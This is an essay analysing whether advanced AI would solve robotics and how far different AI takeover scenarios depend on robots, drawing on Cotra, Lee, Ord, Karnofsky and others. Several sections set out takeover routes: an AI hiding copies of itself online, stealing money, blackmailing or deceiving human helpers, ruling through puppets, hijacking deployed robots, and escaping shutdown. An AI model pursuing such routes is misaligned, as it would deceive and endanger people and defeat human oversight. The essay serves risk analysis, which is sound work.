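# Would advanced AI solve robotics, and does an AI takeover depend on it?

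## What "solving robotics" and "physical takeover" mean

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. It matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI because AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people still do most of the physical work that keeps those chips running. An AI system that took control of the world and meant to stay in control without people would need another way to get that work done. This raises the questions of whether very capable AI would make capable robots easy to build, and how much an AI takeover depends on having them.

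Suppose a very capable AI system runs in a data centre powered by a nearby plant, and a bearing wears out in one of the plant's cooling pumps. The AI can read the vibration data, find the fault, order the bearing and write an excellent repair procedure. A technician today would then have to walk to the pump, close the valves, loosen bolts that may have rusted, lift out the old part, seat the new one without damaging it and check for leaks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if people were still maintaining power plants themselves and all suddenly died, AI systems might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough to keep the grid up, though they might also find some creative way round the problem. An AI could get the pump repaired without a robot by paying, deceiving or threatening the technician, but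 it would still need the technician.

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against the will of the people they took it from. A *physical takeover* is the narrower case in which that control rests on the AI's own command of physical force and production, meaning machines that guard, mine, build and repair on its orders. An AI that ruled through obedient officials and soldiers would have taken over, but not physically. Cotra finds the word "takeover" confusing, so she prefers to forecast self-sufficient AI, her term for AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Whether a takeover is physical matters because people can refuse to cooperate. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that physical routes to harm now run mostly through humans, and that the most dangerous actions need several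 people to go along with them.

### What a robot consists of

A robot has a body, sensors, actuators and a policy. The body is a set of rigid parts joined together, usually ending in a gripper or a hand. The sensors are mainly cameras, sometimes with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and proprioceptive sensors, which report the position of the robot's own joints. An *actuator* moves a joint and is usually an electric motor with a gearbox. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* lists roughly these parts for the humanoid robots that Silicon Valley companies are building. Other industries have made many of the parts cheap. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and several other robot companies, credits smartphones for small cameras and motion sensors, and electric scooters for strong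 motors and batteries.

The *robot policy* is the program or neural network that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats a learned policy as a conditional probability, which one can write as

$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (camera images and joint readings), $l$ is an optional instruction in words, and $a_{t+1:t+k}$ are the next $k$ actions. Given a picture of the pump and the instruction "loosen the upper left bolt", the policy outputs a short series of arm and gripper movements. The cameras then take a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

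This makes *manipulation*, the handling of objects with a gripper or hand, sound like choosing the right path through space. Brooks calls that the mistake newcomers keep making. The engineer has to decide which forces to apply and when, and the motion results from how those forces act on the object. A wrench that follows the correct path will still fail to turn a rusted bolt if it applies too little force, and will shear the bolt off if it applies too much.

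### How engineers obtain a policy

The oldest method is to write the policy by hand. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in car factories, where a fast, strong and precise arm repeats a programmed motion inside a fenced cell. The arm can't adapt to its surroundings, so engineers have to arrange the surroundings to suit it, which is expensive. When a carmaker fits a new line for welded car bodies into an existing plant, total integration can cost four to six times as much as the robots. It would be impractical to build a cell around every pump that might someday need repair.

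A policy can also come from imitating people. A person performs the task, often by *teleoperation*, which means controlling the robot's movements from a distance. A neural network then learns to output the movements the person made in each situation. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$ over the recordings, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $s$ the situation, $c$ the task and $a$ the recorded action. This makes the policy more likely to do what the demonstrator did. The most general policies of this type are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on robot recordings. The web data gives the model some knowledge of objects, such as what a wrench is.

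With trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*, the robot makes its own attempts and receives a reward when it succeeds. The aim is a policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, c)$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ on task $c$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On physical robots this is slow. Knuhtsen and colleagues recount a 2015 experiment in which 700 hours of grasping attempts brought a robot to 80% accuracy, and companies later ran "arm farms", collections of robot arms that practised grasping for months. Attempts in simulation are far cheaper and break nothing. But simulated physics never quite matches the real kind, and a policy developed in simulation tends to do worse on a physical robot. Roboticists call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*.

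Many current systems combine these methods. A vision-language-action model first learns from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then makes it more reliable at its owner's tasks.

### Demonstrations, known tasks and unfamiliar places

*Solved robotics* means robots that do nearly all physical work people do, at a similar cost and reliability, in places not prepared for them. Much of the evidence people offer for rapid progress is about robots that do less than this. It helps to separate three levels: a demonstration, reliable work on known tasks, and reliable work on unfamiliar tasks in unprepared places.

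A demonstration shows that a robot did a task at least once, under conditions its builders chose, but not how often it fails. For reliable work on known tasks, the robot has to repeat the task thousands of times and fail rarely enough that a customer will pay for it. Brooks estimates that getting from a demonstration to 99.9% success takes ten or more years of steady improvement, and that each further nine takes another ten. This is one experienced builder's rule of thumb, based on decades in which people did the engineering, so we can't use it to estimate how long the same work would take with very capable AI. Experience with warehouse robots does support him on the difficulty. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, robots that pick items out of bins eventually reached 99% success, and getting from there to 99.99% was almost as hard as reaching 99%. New kinds of item kept lowering the success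 rate.

Suppose the pump repair takes 50 actions, all of which must succeed, and the robot cannot recover from a failure. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, the whole repair succeeds about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). At 99.9% per action, the repair succeeds about 95% of the time, and at 99.99%, about 99.5%. A robot that notices a failed action and safely tries again would do much better, so the ability to recover may help as much as another nine of per-action reliability.

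The pump job requires reliable work on unfamiliar tasks in unprepared places, such as repairing a make of pump absent from the policy's training, in a building designed for people, with bad light and a seized bolt. Today's most general policies can't yet do this. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, write that such policies often lack the reliability for robust deployment, and that the usual remedy is further training on the one task at hand. That remedy produces reliability on known tasks. They instead trained a policy on many tasks at once, and it also improved on tasks that were absent from this training. The gain grew with the number and variety of training tasks, and it was larger when the method included a "critic", a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action.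 This is encouraging early evidence about unfamiliar tasks, though they acknowledge that the new tasks have to be related to the old ones.

The definition of solved robotics also sets standards for cost and durability, which may be higher than a takeover would require. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate this point. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, contrasts the human body, which works for decades, with a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. But he also thinks cheap, dependable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. An AI could therefore manage with something short of solved robotics if it had enough time to rebuild its power plants around its robots, but not if it had to keep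 existing plants running from the first day.

### Moravec's paradox and the robots that follow

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but hard or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade, and the idea that what is easy for people is hard for machines became known as *Moravec's paradox*. It suggests that robots will lag well behind AI that reasons. Yet Inference Magazine observes that in most narrative accounts of very rapid AI progress, robots follow soon after powerful AI, and the accounts don't specify what has to be solved. In one such account, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, car factories convert to making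 robots. The robots are no better than today's, but superintelligent AI in a data centre steers them as they weld, screw and build. Cotra, in another post for Planned Obsolescence, expects that AI systems that have taken over AI research would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data. After that, she writes, the main remaining tasks are putting AI in enough places and making enough actuators for it.

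*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the best case for using the paradox against such accounts. Natural selection has strongly favoured better perception and movement for a very long time, while abstract reasoning is recent. Nearly everyone is therefore good at moving, so people mistake it for an easy skill. Ege Erdil infers that the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons will resist automation for longer than software engineering or the abstract parts of research. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replies that nobody has ever tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the remaining tasks are bound to show the pattern. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed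 it around 2012, and that people who find the paradox reassuring about robots could be surprised in the same way.

Narayanan seems right to object to the paradox as a forecasting rule, but his objection doesn't refute the second part of Erdil's argument. Erdil expects AI to master a skill earlier when developers have far more training data for it than a person encounters in a lifetime. Developers have that much data for text, but so far not for robot movement. AI might remove this shortage.

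### Two ways AI could do it, and the production that remains

One possibility is that general models become able to run robots. In a comment under Inference Magazine's essay, a reader argues that people learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so an AI more capable than people should manage it too. Robots would then only have to be good enough for a remote human operator to use. The argument works only if today's robot bodies are adequate. Cotra leans towards thinking that they are closer to adequate than the "brains" that control them. Lee doubts this, mainly because of the hands. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) was an early, modest test of a related idea. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, split into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to the AI model Claude succeeded in about half the time. People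 still directed the work, so the result measures how much Claude helped them.

The other possibility is that AI agents do the robotics research. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents ran experiments on eight two-armed robot stations, read the logs and rewrote the training code, reaching 99% success on tasks such as cutting a zip tie. On the scale above, that is progress towards reliable work on known tasks. Such research could eventually extend to better hands and motors, which a general model that only operates existing robots would not provide. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a simulated design, hardware that has been built and a machine redesigned by AI alone are different categories of evidence. The drawback of this route is time. Inference Magazine notes that a better AI researcher can be tested entirely inside a computer, while testing a better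 robot needs expensive feedback from the real world.

Neither possibility supplies the robots. Once a policy works, copying it costs almost nothing, but every robot body has to be manufactured. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with human-like abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Cotra replies that production may already be under way, at perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year, and that if better AI made those bodies useful, one could extrapolate from there. Their positions are closer than they sound. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, both within Lee's range, even if no robot ever wore out. A much faster path would need a shorter doubling time, as in the "industrial explosion" described by the researchers Davidson and Hadshar, where automated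 factories build more automated factories. A handful of repair robots could be enough for one power plant, but a physical takeover would also need enough robots for the mines, chip factories and grids.

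## Which kinds of AI takeover need robots

The claim that an AI takeover requires robots could mean that AI systems need them to seize power, to hold it afterwards, or to survive once no people are left. The usual evidence bears on different versions of this claim. For example, people cite dictators who never fought in person, which is relevant to seizing power, and power plants that stop when nobody repairs them, which is relevant to surviving without people.

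### Surviving without people

An AI needs robots most if it means to outlive humanity. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that to be self-sufficient, such an AI would need chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry. This physical infrastructure would have to be complete enough for the AI to keep copying itself indefinitely without people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will reach this point within ten years, while Lee expects it much later.

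Her argument from dependence is that an AI would destroy itself if it killed the people who run its power plants and make its chips before it could replace them. An AI with any goal left to pursue would therefore have a strong reason to wait.

To replace those people and just avoid powering down, Cotra writes, the AI systems would have to operate swarms of robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings around the chips. The systems could at first make more copies of themselves through software, since smaller models and more efficient code would let more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines (which print the patterns with light), and build data centres and new power sources. At a still larger scale, the AI systems would face material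 shortages, heat and pollution from their own industry, and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI could probably kill everyone and survive even if it started with somewhat less than this. If its chips lasted five years on average, for example, and its robots could already keep the power on, it would have a few years to restart chip production. It is unclear whether that would be long enough. In a debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that are hard to learn from a textbook, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra answers that automating these workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies would already have trained AI systems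 on what the workers know. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

If Cotra is right about the training, it has to happen while the experts are alive, so an AI would have a reason to keep them alive until it has learned from them. Their unwritten knowledge then looks more like a cause of delay than a permanent obstacle.

The argument from dependence doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own destruction. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, points out that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots. That would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, because nothing would be left in control.

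Even this may take more physical capacity than the post allows. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They judged it very hard, though not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to keep acting against isolated communities while the society that supplied its electricity was collapsing. Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail unless the AI could keep operating without human support. The AI would also need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing.

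*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND's full report treats widespread, generally capable robots as a requirement for the pathogen scenario, when an AI could hire or convince people instead. That seems right about the beginning of an attack. It's harder to see who would finish one, since by then the helpers would be dying or would know what they had helped to do.

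### Ruling through people

Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could then become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building the machines that would replace them.

Coefficient Giving cites her for the stronger conclusion that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency, because an AI that compromises the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. That's a good reason for an AI not to kill or disable those people, but it doesn't show that the AI couldn't rule them. The forum post on robotic infrastructure assumes that an AI could become the world's sole ruler by enslaving people, without any robots.

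Still, people have leverage over an AI that depends on them. Human rulers have always depended on others to grow food and carry weapons, yet many stayed in power for decades because anyone who disobeyed alone was likely to suffer for it. An AI could probably watch its subjects more closely than any of those rulers did. But an AI would stop running if technicians shut down enough power plants, whereas a dictator can keep giving orders during a general strike. People have more leverage when the AI needs more of them and when each of them is harder to replace.

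### How many people an AI population needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but says she doesn't know the real number. She would like somebody to map the whole production chain, work out what people and machines each do, and track how the number shrinks. She thinks it matters a great deal for judging the threat whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain the AIs.

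An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would have to govern and maintain something like a large country, because those workers need food, housing, hospitals and schools for their children, and other people have to provide these. It could hardly hide this, and it would need the cooperation of existing institutions or the power to replace them. A few thousand workers, however, could live in a handful of guarded compounds on stored food. An AI that needed only those few thousand could let everyone else die and still survive, even though its robots couldn't yet do everything. So AI's dependence on human workers protects most of humanity only while it needs a large number of them, and that protection could disappear well before AI is fully self-sufficient.

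An AI may not need these people to be skilled. Cotra describes an AI population sustained by unskilled labourers who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo also mentions unskilled workers coached by AI as a possible step towards a robot economy. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Coaching wouldn't reduce the number of people the AI needs, but it would take away much of experts' leverage, because the AI could replace a chip engineer who goes on strike with almost anyone who has working hands.

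Lee rejects the idea that thousands of people could be enough. Cotra imagines millions of robot bodies, with people doing what the robots can't, as in highly automated factories today. Lee replies that this remaining work is spread over the whole world. People cut timber, climb poles to replace cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. Even if a robot could do 99% of such a job, he argues, someone would have to be there for the other 1%, and if the AI needed a resource from a mine in Chile, a person would have to be at that mine. He says at one point that tens of millions of people would be needed, and at another that the number could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

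A rough calculation supports his point. Suppose an AI's economy has 20,000 mines, power plants, substations and factories, and each needs one person on call at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with each person working 40, each site needs 4.2 people, or 84,000 in total. This holds even if each person does only ten minutes of real work a day. Automation can therefore cut human labour by 99% while cutting the number of people needed by much less.

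The AI could bring the number down by flying people between sites and accepting some delays, keeping large stocks of spare parts, or concentrating production in fewer places. It could also stop making most of what people consume, although Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, notes that the chips and energy AI needs are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. These changes could plausibly bring the total below Lee's range, but getting from 84,000 to 1,000 would require a very different industrial system.

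Lee says that if an AI could get by with only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that break down every week and constantly repair or replace them. An AI that needed only a thousand human workers therefore wouldn't need them for long, since it could probably replace them with bad robots. Cotra expects a period in which people still do occasional tasks and nobody can tell how hard they would be to replace. An AI with plenty of time would have reason to wait until this was clear, but one that expected its developers to shut it down soon might risk a takeover earlier.

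### Seizing power

The philosopher Toby Ord considers the idea that an AI would need robots to take control a major misconception, spread by Hollywood and the media. He argues against it in *The Precipice*, in a passage excerpted in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). An AI without robots can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord argues that these are exactly what it needs. He points to Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who came to rule vast territories because they could talk millions of people into fighting for them. An AI that could entice or coerce people in the same way wouldn't need robots.

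Ord illustrates this with a possible sequence of events. An AI gets access to the internet, hides thousands of copies of itself, and takes over millions of poorly protected computers. It uses them to steal money, then gains human helpers by paying, blackmailing or deceiving them. Ord compares the AI at this stage to a well-resourced criminal underworld, but one that would be much harder to eliminate. He stresses that human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet.

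The step from a criminal underworld to control of the world is much less certain, and Ord only lists options for it, such as manipulating the leaders of major powers or inventing new weapons. The dictators he cites also had advantages that an AI might lack. They were visible people whom their followers believed in, and they usually worked through an existing party, army or clan.

People sometimes act for an AI system even when nobody designed it to recruit them. Coefficient Giving notes cases in which people came to believe an AI was sentient, became attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. These cases show that an AI can win over individuals, but not that it could raise an army. Many helpers wouldn't need to know who they were helping. One reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, comments that he could earn money in remote jobs and use it to hire people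 in cities he will never visit, and that an AI could do the same.

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that such an AI wouldn't even have to be smarter than people, because there could be so many copies of it. He supposes that training the first AI with roughly human abilities takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computers used for training could then supply

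$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of running time, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That would be about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, all with the skills of a capable remote worker. These copies could earn money, operate robots from a distance and recruit human allies. The allies could then buy property for an "AI headquarters", where the AIs could run servers safe from shutdown. The response *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that this requires a huge AI population to coordinate fluidly. Karnofsky does take coordination as a premise, so his numbers show what a united population could do but not how likely it is to unite.

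In Karnofsky's account, the AIs start without robots but often build them later. At their headquarters, they build factories and produce robots, drones and other military equipment until they can defeat everyone else. Karnofsky also considers other means, such as hacking enough computer systems to disable most other people's equipment.

Lee finds the military build-up the least believable part. Even if the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, he thinks somebody would stop the project long before it threatened the world. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airports before factories could be built, and the American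 government would probably notice the deliveries. A network of small secret workshops might produce a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also take heavier weapons that such workshops can't make.

This objection is strong against an AI that has to build an army from nothing while governments are looking for it, but weak against one that gains control of an existing army or government. In the forum post on robotic infrastructure, an AI first takes over one country and rules it secretly through human puppets, so the authorities who would have asked about the factory are working for the AI. It then builds robots that build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machines designed for people. The post guesses that this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but gives little support for that figure. It also acknowledges that the country would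 be most vulnerable to outside attack during this time.

An AI might also take over machines that people have built. A RAND paper warns that millions of robots already sold could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The AI could use these robots to seize power long before they could maintain themselves, though it would still need people to repair them. Fairly small numbers of robots could matter too. Coefficient Giving suggests that a system able to attack world leaders, or to run a biological laboratory by itself, might already pose a catastrophic risk. Such robots would replace human accomplices, who might refuse or go to the police.

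An AI would need far less force to take control than to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million. The organisation argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do, including causing human extinction. The example supports the claim that conquest needs few deaths, but it doesn't show that a conqueror can do without soldiers. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army that could carry out its threats and then occupy the country. An AI in Germany's position would need people willing to fight for it, or machines that could.

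### Organisms and molecular machines in place of robots

An AI might also skip robots altogether. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that a sufficiently powerful mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology, meaning machines built from molecules, which he says could copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. The AI would need human labor only at the start, when someone it had bribed or persuaded would do a little laboratory work without knowing who they were working for.

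If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right, most of the obstacles described so far disappear. The AI wouldn't have to govern tens of millions of workers or explain a factory to local officials. The forum post on robotic infrastructure lists other advantages for the AI, including secrecy until the final strike, growth within weeks, and a place to run its computations outside data centres that people could bomb. The post counts molecular machines as robotic infrastructure, so by its definition an AI would still need robots to rule a world without humans. But better motors, hands and robot policies would have almost no effect on when that happened.

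Cotra can also imagine superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She thinks this could plausibly make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. As a comparison, he notes that engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency, even though aeroplanes are in some respects far more sophisticated than birds.

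Bacteria prove that tiny machines can copy themselves from common materials, but not that anyone can design one that also computes, generates useful power or carries out instructions. The disagreement is largely about how much of that design an AI could do by thinking alone. Yudkowsky cites analyses of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. He also cites AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in reply to critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could do this. Predicting a protein's shape is still much easier than designing a working factory out of proteins. If the design needs thousands of rounds of physical experiments, the AI again depends on laboratories, equipment and people until the experiments are done.

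Almost nobody is trying to settle this with estimates, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. It proposes that researchers pick a technology, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. Without such estimates, a confident date for molecular machines, or a confident dismissal of them, rests mostly on intuition about how far intelligence can replace experiment.

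Engineered organisms that only kill are a much smaller step, but they can't replace robots in general. A pathogen could do some of the work of soldiers, but it can't repair a cooling pump or make a chip. An AI with biological weapons and no robots could threaten people into obedience, but it would still need them to keep running, so killing them would destroy it too.

The table sets the main types of takeover against the physical capacity that each would need.

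| Type of takeover | Physical capacity it needs | Does it need robots? |
|---|---|---|
| AI rules through people, who keep society running | Officials, soldiers and, at Cotra's guess for today, tens of millions of workers | No |
| AI seizes power with machines that people built | Enough drones, weapons or robots within its reach, and people to maintain them | Yes, but they needn't maintain or reproduce themselves |
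| AI keeps a small captive workforce and lets everyone else die | Perhaps millions of robot bodies and thousands of people; Lee doubts that so few people could be enough | Yes, for nearly all physical work |
| AI outlives humanity using conventional industry | Mines, chip factories, power and repair, all without people | Yes, for all physical work |
| AI outlives humanity using molecular machines | A laboratory and a few helpers at first, then machines that copy themselves | Not mechanical ones, if the technology is possible |

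## Why robots still fail at ordinary work

An AI that meant to keep only a few thousand people, or none, would need robots that do ordinary work without supervision, which today's robots can't do. The problem may be the "brain", the policy that chooses each movement, or a body too weak, fragile or poor at sensing touch to carry the movement out. A developer can copy a better policy onto every existing robot within hours, but a better hand takes design, testing and a factory. If the brain is the weak part, very capable AI could make existing robots useful almost at once.

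Driverless cars were held back mainly by their software. People had driven cars for a century before computers could, so the hardware was clearly adequate, and in her debate with Lee, Cotra suggests that humanoid robots are probably in a similar position. Even so, progress was slow. Lee recalls in the same debate that the software of Waymo, the robotaxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo now operates in more than ten American cities, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, an essay on whether AI could automate physical labour, but it still has to map each new city and build custom software for it. Driving also requires less physical skill than most manual work, since a car mainly has to avoid touching things.

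### How failures add up

Small failure rates compound over a long job, as the pump repair showed. If the robot can't recover from a failure, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time when each step has a 99% chance of success, 90% of the time at 99.9%, and 99% of the time at 99.99%.

Robots can complete far more jobs if they can recover from mistakes. Suppose a robot gets 99% of steps right, notices nine in ten of its failures, and safely retries each failed step once. Only about 0.11% of steps then fail for good, and a 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% without recovery. The robot can do this with the same body if it gets better at noticing failures, such as a bolt that hasn't turned, and a more capable AI could plausibly provide that improvement. Some failures can't be fixed by trying again, though, such as a sheared bolt or a cracked pipe.

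For a robot that repeats one short task all day, what matters is how often it stops. If each attempt takes $\tau$ seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{mean time between failures} = \frac{\tau}{1-p}$$

A robot that attempts one task a minute and succeeds 99% of the time fails every 100 minutes on average, or about five times in an eight-hour shift, and someone must clear each failure. If that takes five minutes, one attendant can look after at most 20 such robots. At 90% success, the limit is two. At 99.99% it is 2,000, provided that many robots could fit within walking distance of one person. Reliability therefore strongly affects how many people an AI would still need.

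### Robots at work in 2026

Most published figures on robots at work come from the companies that make or buy them. One exception is PhAIL, a public leaderboard run by the start-up Positronic Robotics, which doesn't make the models it ranks. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test in which a robot arm moves items one by one from one tote to another, as in a warehouse. Every model uses the same arm, gripper and objects for hundreds of runs, and the person running the trial doesn't know which model is in control. Positronic's *Is Physical AI Ready?* lists the first four entrants, which came from Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and Hugging Face.

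In April 2026 the best of the models reached 5% of human throughput and needed human help about every four minutes, according to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides on the results. NVIDIA's model lost 22 percentage points when something blocked a camera. The PhAIL team had fine-tuned these openly available models itself, so a developer who spent months on one customer's task might do much better.

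Two humanoid projects seem to confirm this, though both sets of figures come from the companies involved. A Xiaomi humanoid feeds special nuts to a station in an electric-car factory. It worked there for three hours in March 2026, and Xiaomi has since claimed a large improvement, as Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports. About a dozen Kuavo humanoids made by Leju Robotics load and unload parts in a Chinese wheel-bearing factory. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts their success rate above 98%. The table converts these rates into interruptions, assuming that Xiaomi's cycle time hasn't changed since March. The figure for PhAIL is the measured time between assists.

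| Robot and task | Reported success | Time per cycle | Mean time between failures | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi humanoid feeding nuts, March 2026 | 90.2% | 76 s | 13 min | 37 |
| The same task, July 2026 | 98% | 76 s | 63 min | 8 |
| People at the same task | about 99% | 76 s | 127 min | 4 |
| Kuavo humanoids loading bearings | over 98% | 35–40 s | 30 min or more | up to 16 |
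| Best model in the PhAIL test | not comparable | not comparable | about 4 min | about 120 |

Xiaomi's failure rate fell almost fivefold in four months. If it kept falling that fast, it would reach 0.01% in a little over a year, far sooner than the ten years Brooks allows for each extra nine of reliability. Waymo's history is a reason to doubt this, because engineers tend to fix the common failures first, and the remaining ones are rarer and stranger. Chip.pl also notes that Xiaomi hasn't disclosed how it counted attempts, how often people stepped in, or how often the robot needed service. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and folding empty containers, the robot's success rate is still 90%.

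The Kuavo robots' 98% success rate took a lot of work to reach. At first their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. Success rates above 95% were feasible in the laboratory, but the factory had oil stains, passing workers and changing light, so the engineers had to keep adding data collected there. The robots are also slow, taking 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15. City News Service reports about 1,000 hours of running time and 60,000 parts after a year. If those hours are the total for all the robots, which fits the cycle time best, each one worked for less than 100 hours, or about two weeks of a full-time job.

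The best public evidence of endurance comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, where a Figure 02 humanoid worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It did only that task, in surroundings that people had prepared and monitored. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a different part, a different position or an unforeseen situation is enough to make a humanoid slow down or stop. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that performance breaks down quickly on tasks for which the robots have little training.

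All of this is reliable work on known tasks, or something close to it. There is much less evidence about unfamiliar places. In September 2026 Figure claimed that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, on tasks including tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a version of the model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. If an independent group could reproduce Figure's result, it would be a real advance in adapting to new surroundings. But a household robot that fails at almost half its chores still needs a person nearby, and so would a pump-repair robot with the same failure rate.

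### Hands, batteries and wear

Better policies alone might not make such robots dependable, because their bodies, especially their hands, also fall short of ours. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. Inference Magazine compares this with 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world. The difference in sensitivity is far larger. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the maker of one robot hand advertises 17 tactile sensors and another hand has 94.

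Electric motors scale down badly, which makes it hard to build a robot hand that is both strong and delicate. A motor small enough for a finger produces little turning force and a lot of heat. A gearbox multiplies the force but also makes the joint heavier and slower to yield when the finger touches something. Researchers are working on artificial muscles and electronic skin that might avoid this trade-off.

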